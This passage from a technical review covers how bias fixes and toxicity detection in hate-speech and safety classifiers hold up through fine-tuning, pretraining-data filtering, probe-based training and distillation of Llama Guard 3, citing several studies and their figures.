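| Gab posts, after Stormfront posts | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront posts, after Gab posts | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The correction clearly persisted when both rounds used posts from the same source. When the sources differed, most of the improvement came from the extra training data, and the penalty's additional gain was within the variation between runs. Applying the penalty in the final round worked best in all three cases, so an early repair is mainly useful to developers who can't correct the final classifier directly.

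Trying to fix several biases at once was less reliable. A backbone corrected for bias on both identity terms and African American Language, using Gab posts and tweets, reduced both biases in later classifiers. When Stormfront posts replaced the Gab posts, one version had a bias score of 21.3 on identity terms, slightly worse than with the original backbone.

### Why the repair can survive fine-tuning

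Steed and colleagues found that debiasing RoBERTa's vectors had little effect on classifiers later trained from the model. Jin and colleagues instead changed how the whole model used identity terms to make a decision, and the later task involved the same kind of decision. Their first round of training also supplied labelled examples of hate speech, which debiasing the vectors does not provide.

Jin and colleagues explain the lasting effect through gradients. In one small training step with learning rate $\eta$, a term's influence changes by approximately

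$$\Delta\phi \approx -\eta\,\nabla\phi \cdot \nabla\ell.$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi$ describes how the term's influence responds to small changes in the weights. If it is close to zero, the first steps of fine-tuning barely change the influence, even if a change would fit the new data better. In the measurements, the penalty reduced both the influence and its gradient, and both stayed low throughout the second round. Debiasing the vectors alone does not ensure a small gradient, so later training can restore the old association.

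They also tried setting the embeddings of identity terms to zero before fine-tuning on Gab posts. This lowered the bias score from 20.0 to 12.0, about as much as the transferred correction did, but the classifier's F1 fell from 49.6 to 43.8. Zeroing an embedding removes the word's meaning along with the bias, and a hate-speech classifier often needs information about which group a sentence mentions.

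For African American Language, blanking common dialect words raised the share of ordinary tweets flagged as toxic or spam from 21% to 38%. Using a backbone corrected on another dataset reduced the share to 19%, but so did blanking the words in a backbone that had already been through a first round of training. The order of the steps therefore matters as well as the type of repair.

Freezing the corrected backbone to protect the repair usually made results worse. It reduced bias when the correction used data from Stormfront and the final data came from Gab. But in the dialect test, it raised the share of tweets flagged from 19% to 35% and reduced accuracy from 91% to 83%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a new head on a frozen backbone has fewer ways to fit the data and may rely on simple, misleading cues.

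### Cleaner pretraining can make a worse detector

Developers often remove toxic text from pretraining data so that chatbots will write less of it, but this can weaken a safety classifier. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on text with different amounts of toxic content removed, then fine-tuned each to identify toxic language. Removing more toxic text made the models less likely to generate toxic text but worse at identifying it. The fine-tuning and test data were the same for every model, so the difference came from pretraining.

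Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with probes in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abuse. They then trained a probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between positions. The model with 25% 4chan text had an average probe accuracy about 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than the model with none, and more of its heads gave especially accurate probes.

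Li and colleagues suggest that a rare concept has to share directions in the model's vectors with unrelated concepts. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a concept's direction, scaled to length one. If $E_i$ is high, a probe for toxicity may also react to something harmless. Entanglement fell in a toy model as the rare pattern became more common in its training data. But in the OLMo experiment, the model with 4chan text also trained on more text overall (25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion), which may account for part of its advantage.

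Changing a backbone after pretraining can also affect its probes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a language model to write less toxic text, using a separate text classifier to score its answers. Afterwards, existing toxicity probes had an AUROC of 0.87, and newly trained ones reached only 0.77. When ten probes scored the answers instead, toxicity still fell, from 23% to 15%, and the probes' AUROC stayed at about 0.99. Developers should therefore retest a monitored model's probes after training it to be safer, and may need to choose a training method that keeps the probes effective.

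For detection, these three studies tested only toxic language. They did not test whether different pretraining data would correct a reward model's values or a classifier's trouble with a dialect.

### Moving a classifier to another backbone

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the judgements of an existing one, the teacher. It lets a developer replace the backbone while keeping most of what the old classifier learned. Cruz Filho and colleagues distilled Llama Guard 3 8B into students with different pretrained backbones and into small networks with no pretraining, then tested them on prompts the teacher had not labelled.

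The choice of student had a large effect on false alarms. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.8% for a student built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 10.3% for DistilBERT and 20.7% for MiniLM. The two small neural networks without pretraining flagged about 20%. The students had the same teacher and training prompts but also differed in size, design and training method, so pretraining alone may not explain the gap.

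Some faults change when a student model replaces its teacher. DistilBERT caught 4,442 of 5,761 harmful prompts and its teacher caught 4,241, so DistilBERT must have caught at least 201 that the teacher missed. It also raised about twice as many false alarms as the teacher.

Other faults passed through the labels. Llama Guard 3 often failed to flag personal information and marked some prompts as safe even though they came from collections written to be harmful. The researchers corrected these labels where they could, but they could correct only the faults they noticed. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, especially when the student relies heavily on the teacher. That result concerns neural networks in general, and Cruz Filho and colleagues did not measure how often their students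 repeated the teacher's individual mistakes.

Every classifier, including the teacher, caught only about 14% of harmful advice. Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definition of the category, because models of very different sizes and designs all failed. But all the students learned from labels produced by the same teacher, Llama Guard 3, so they could also have inherited its failure. Training the same students on labels written by people would help separate the two explanations.
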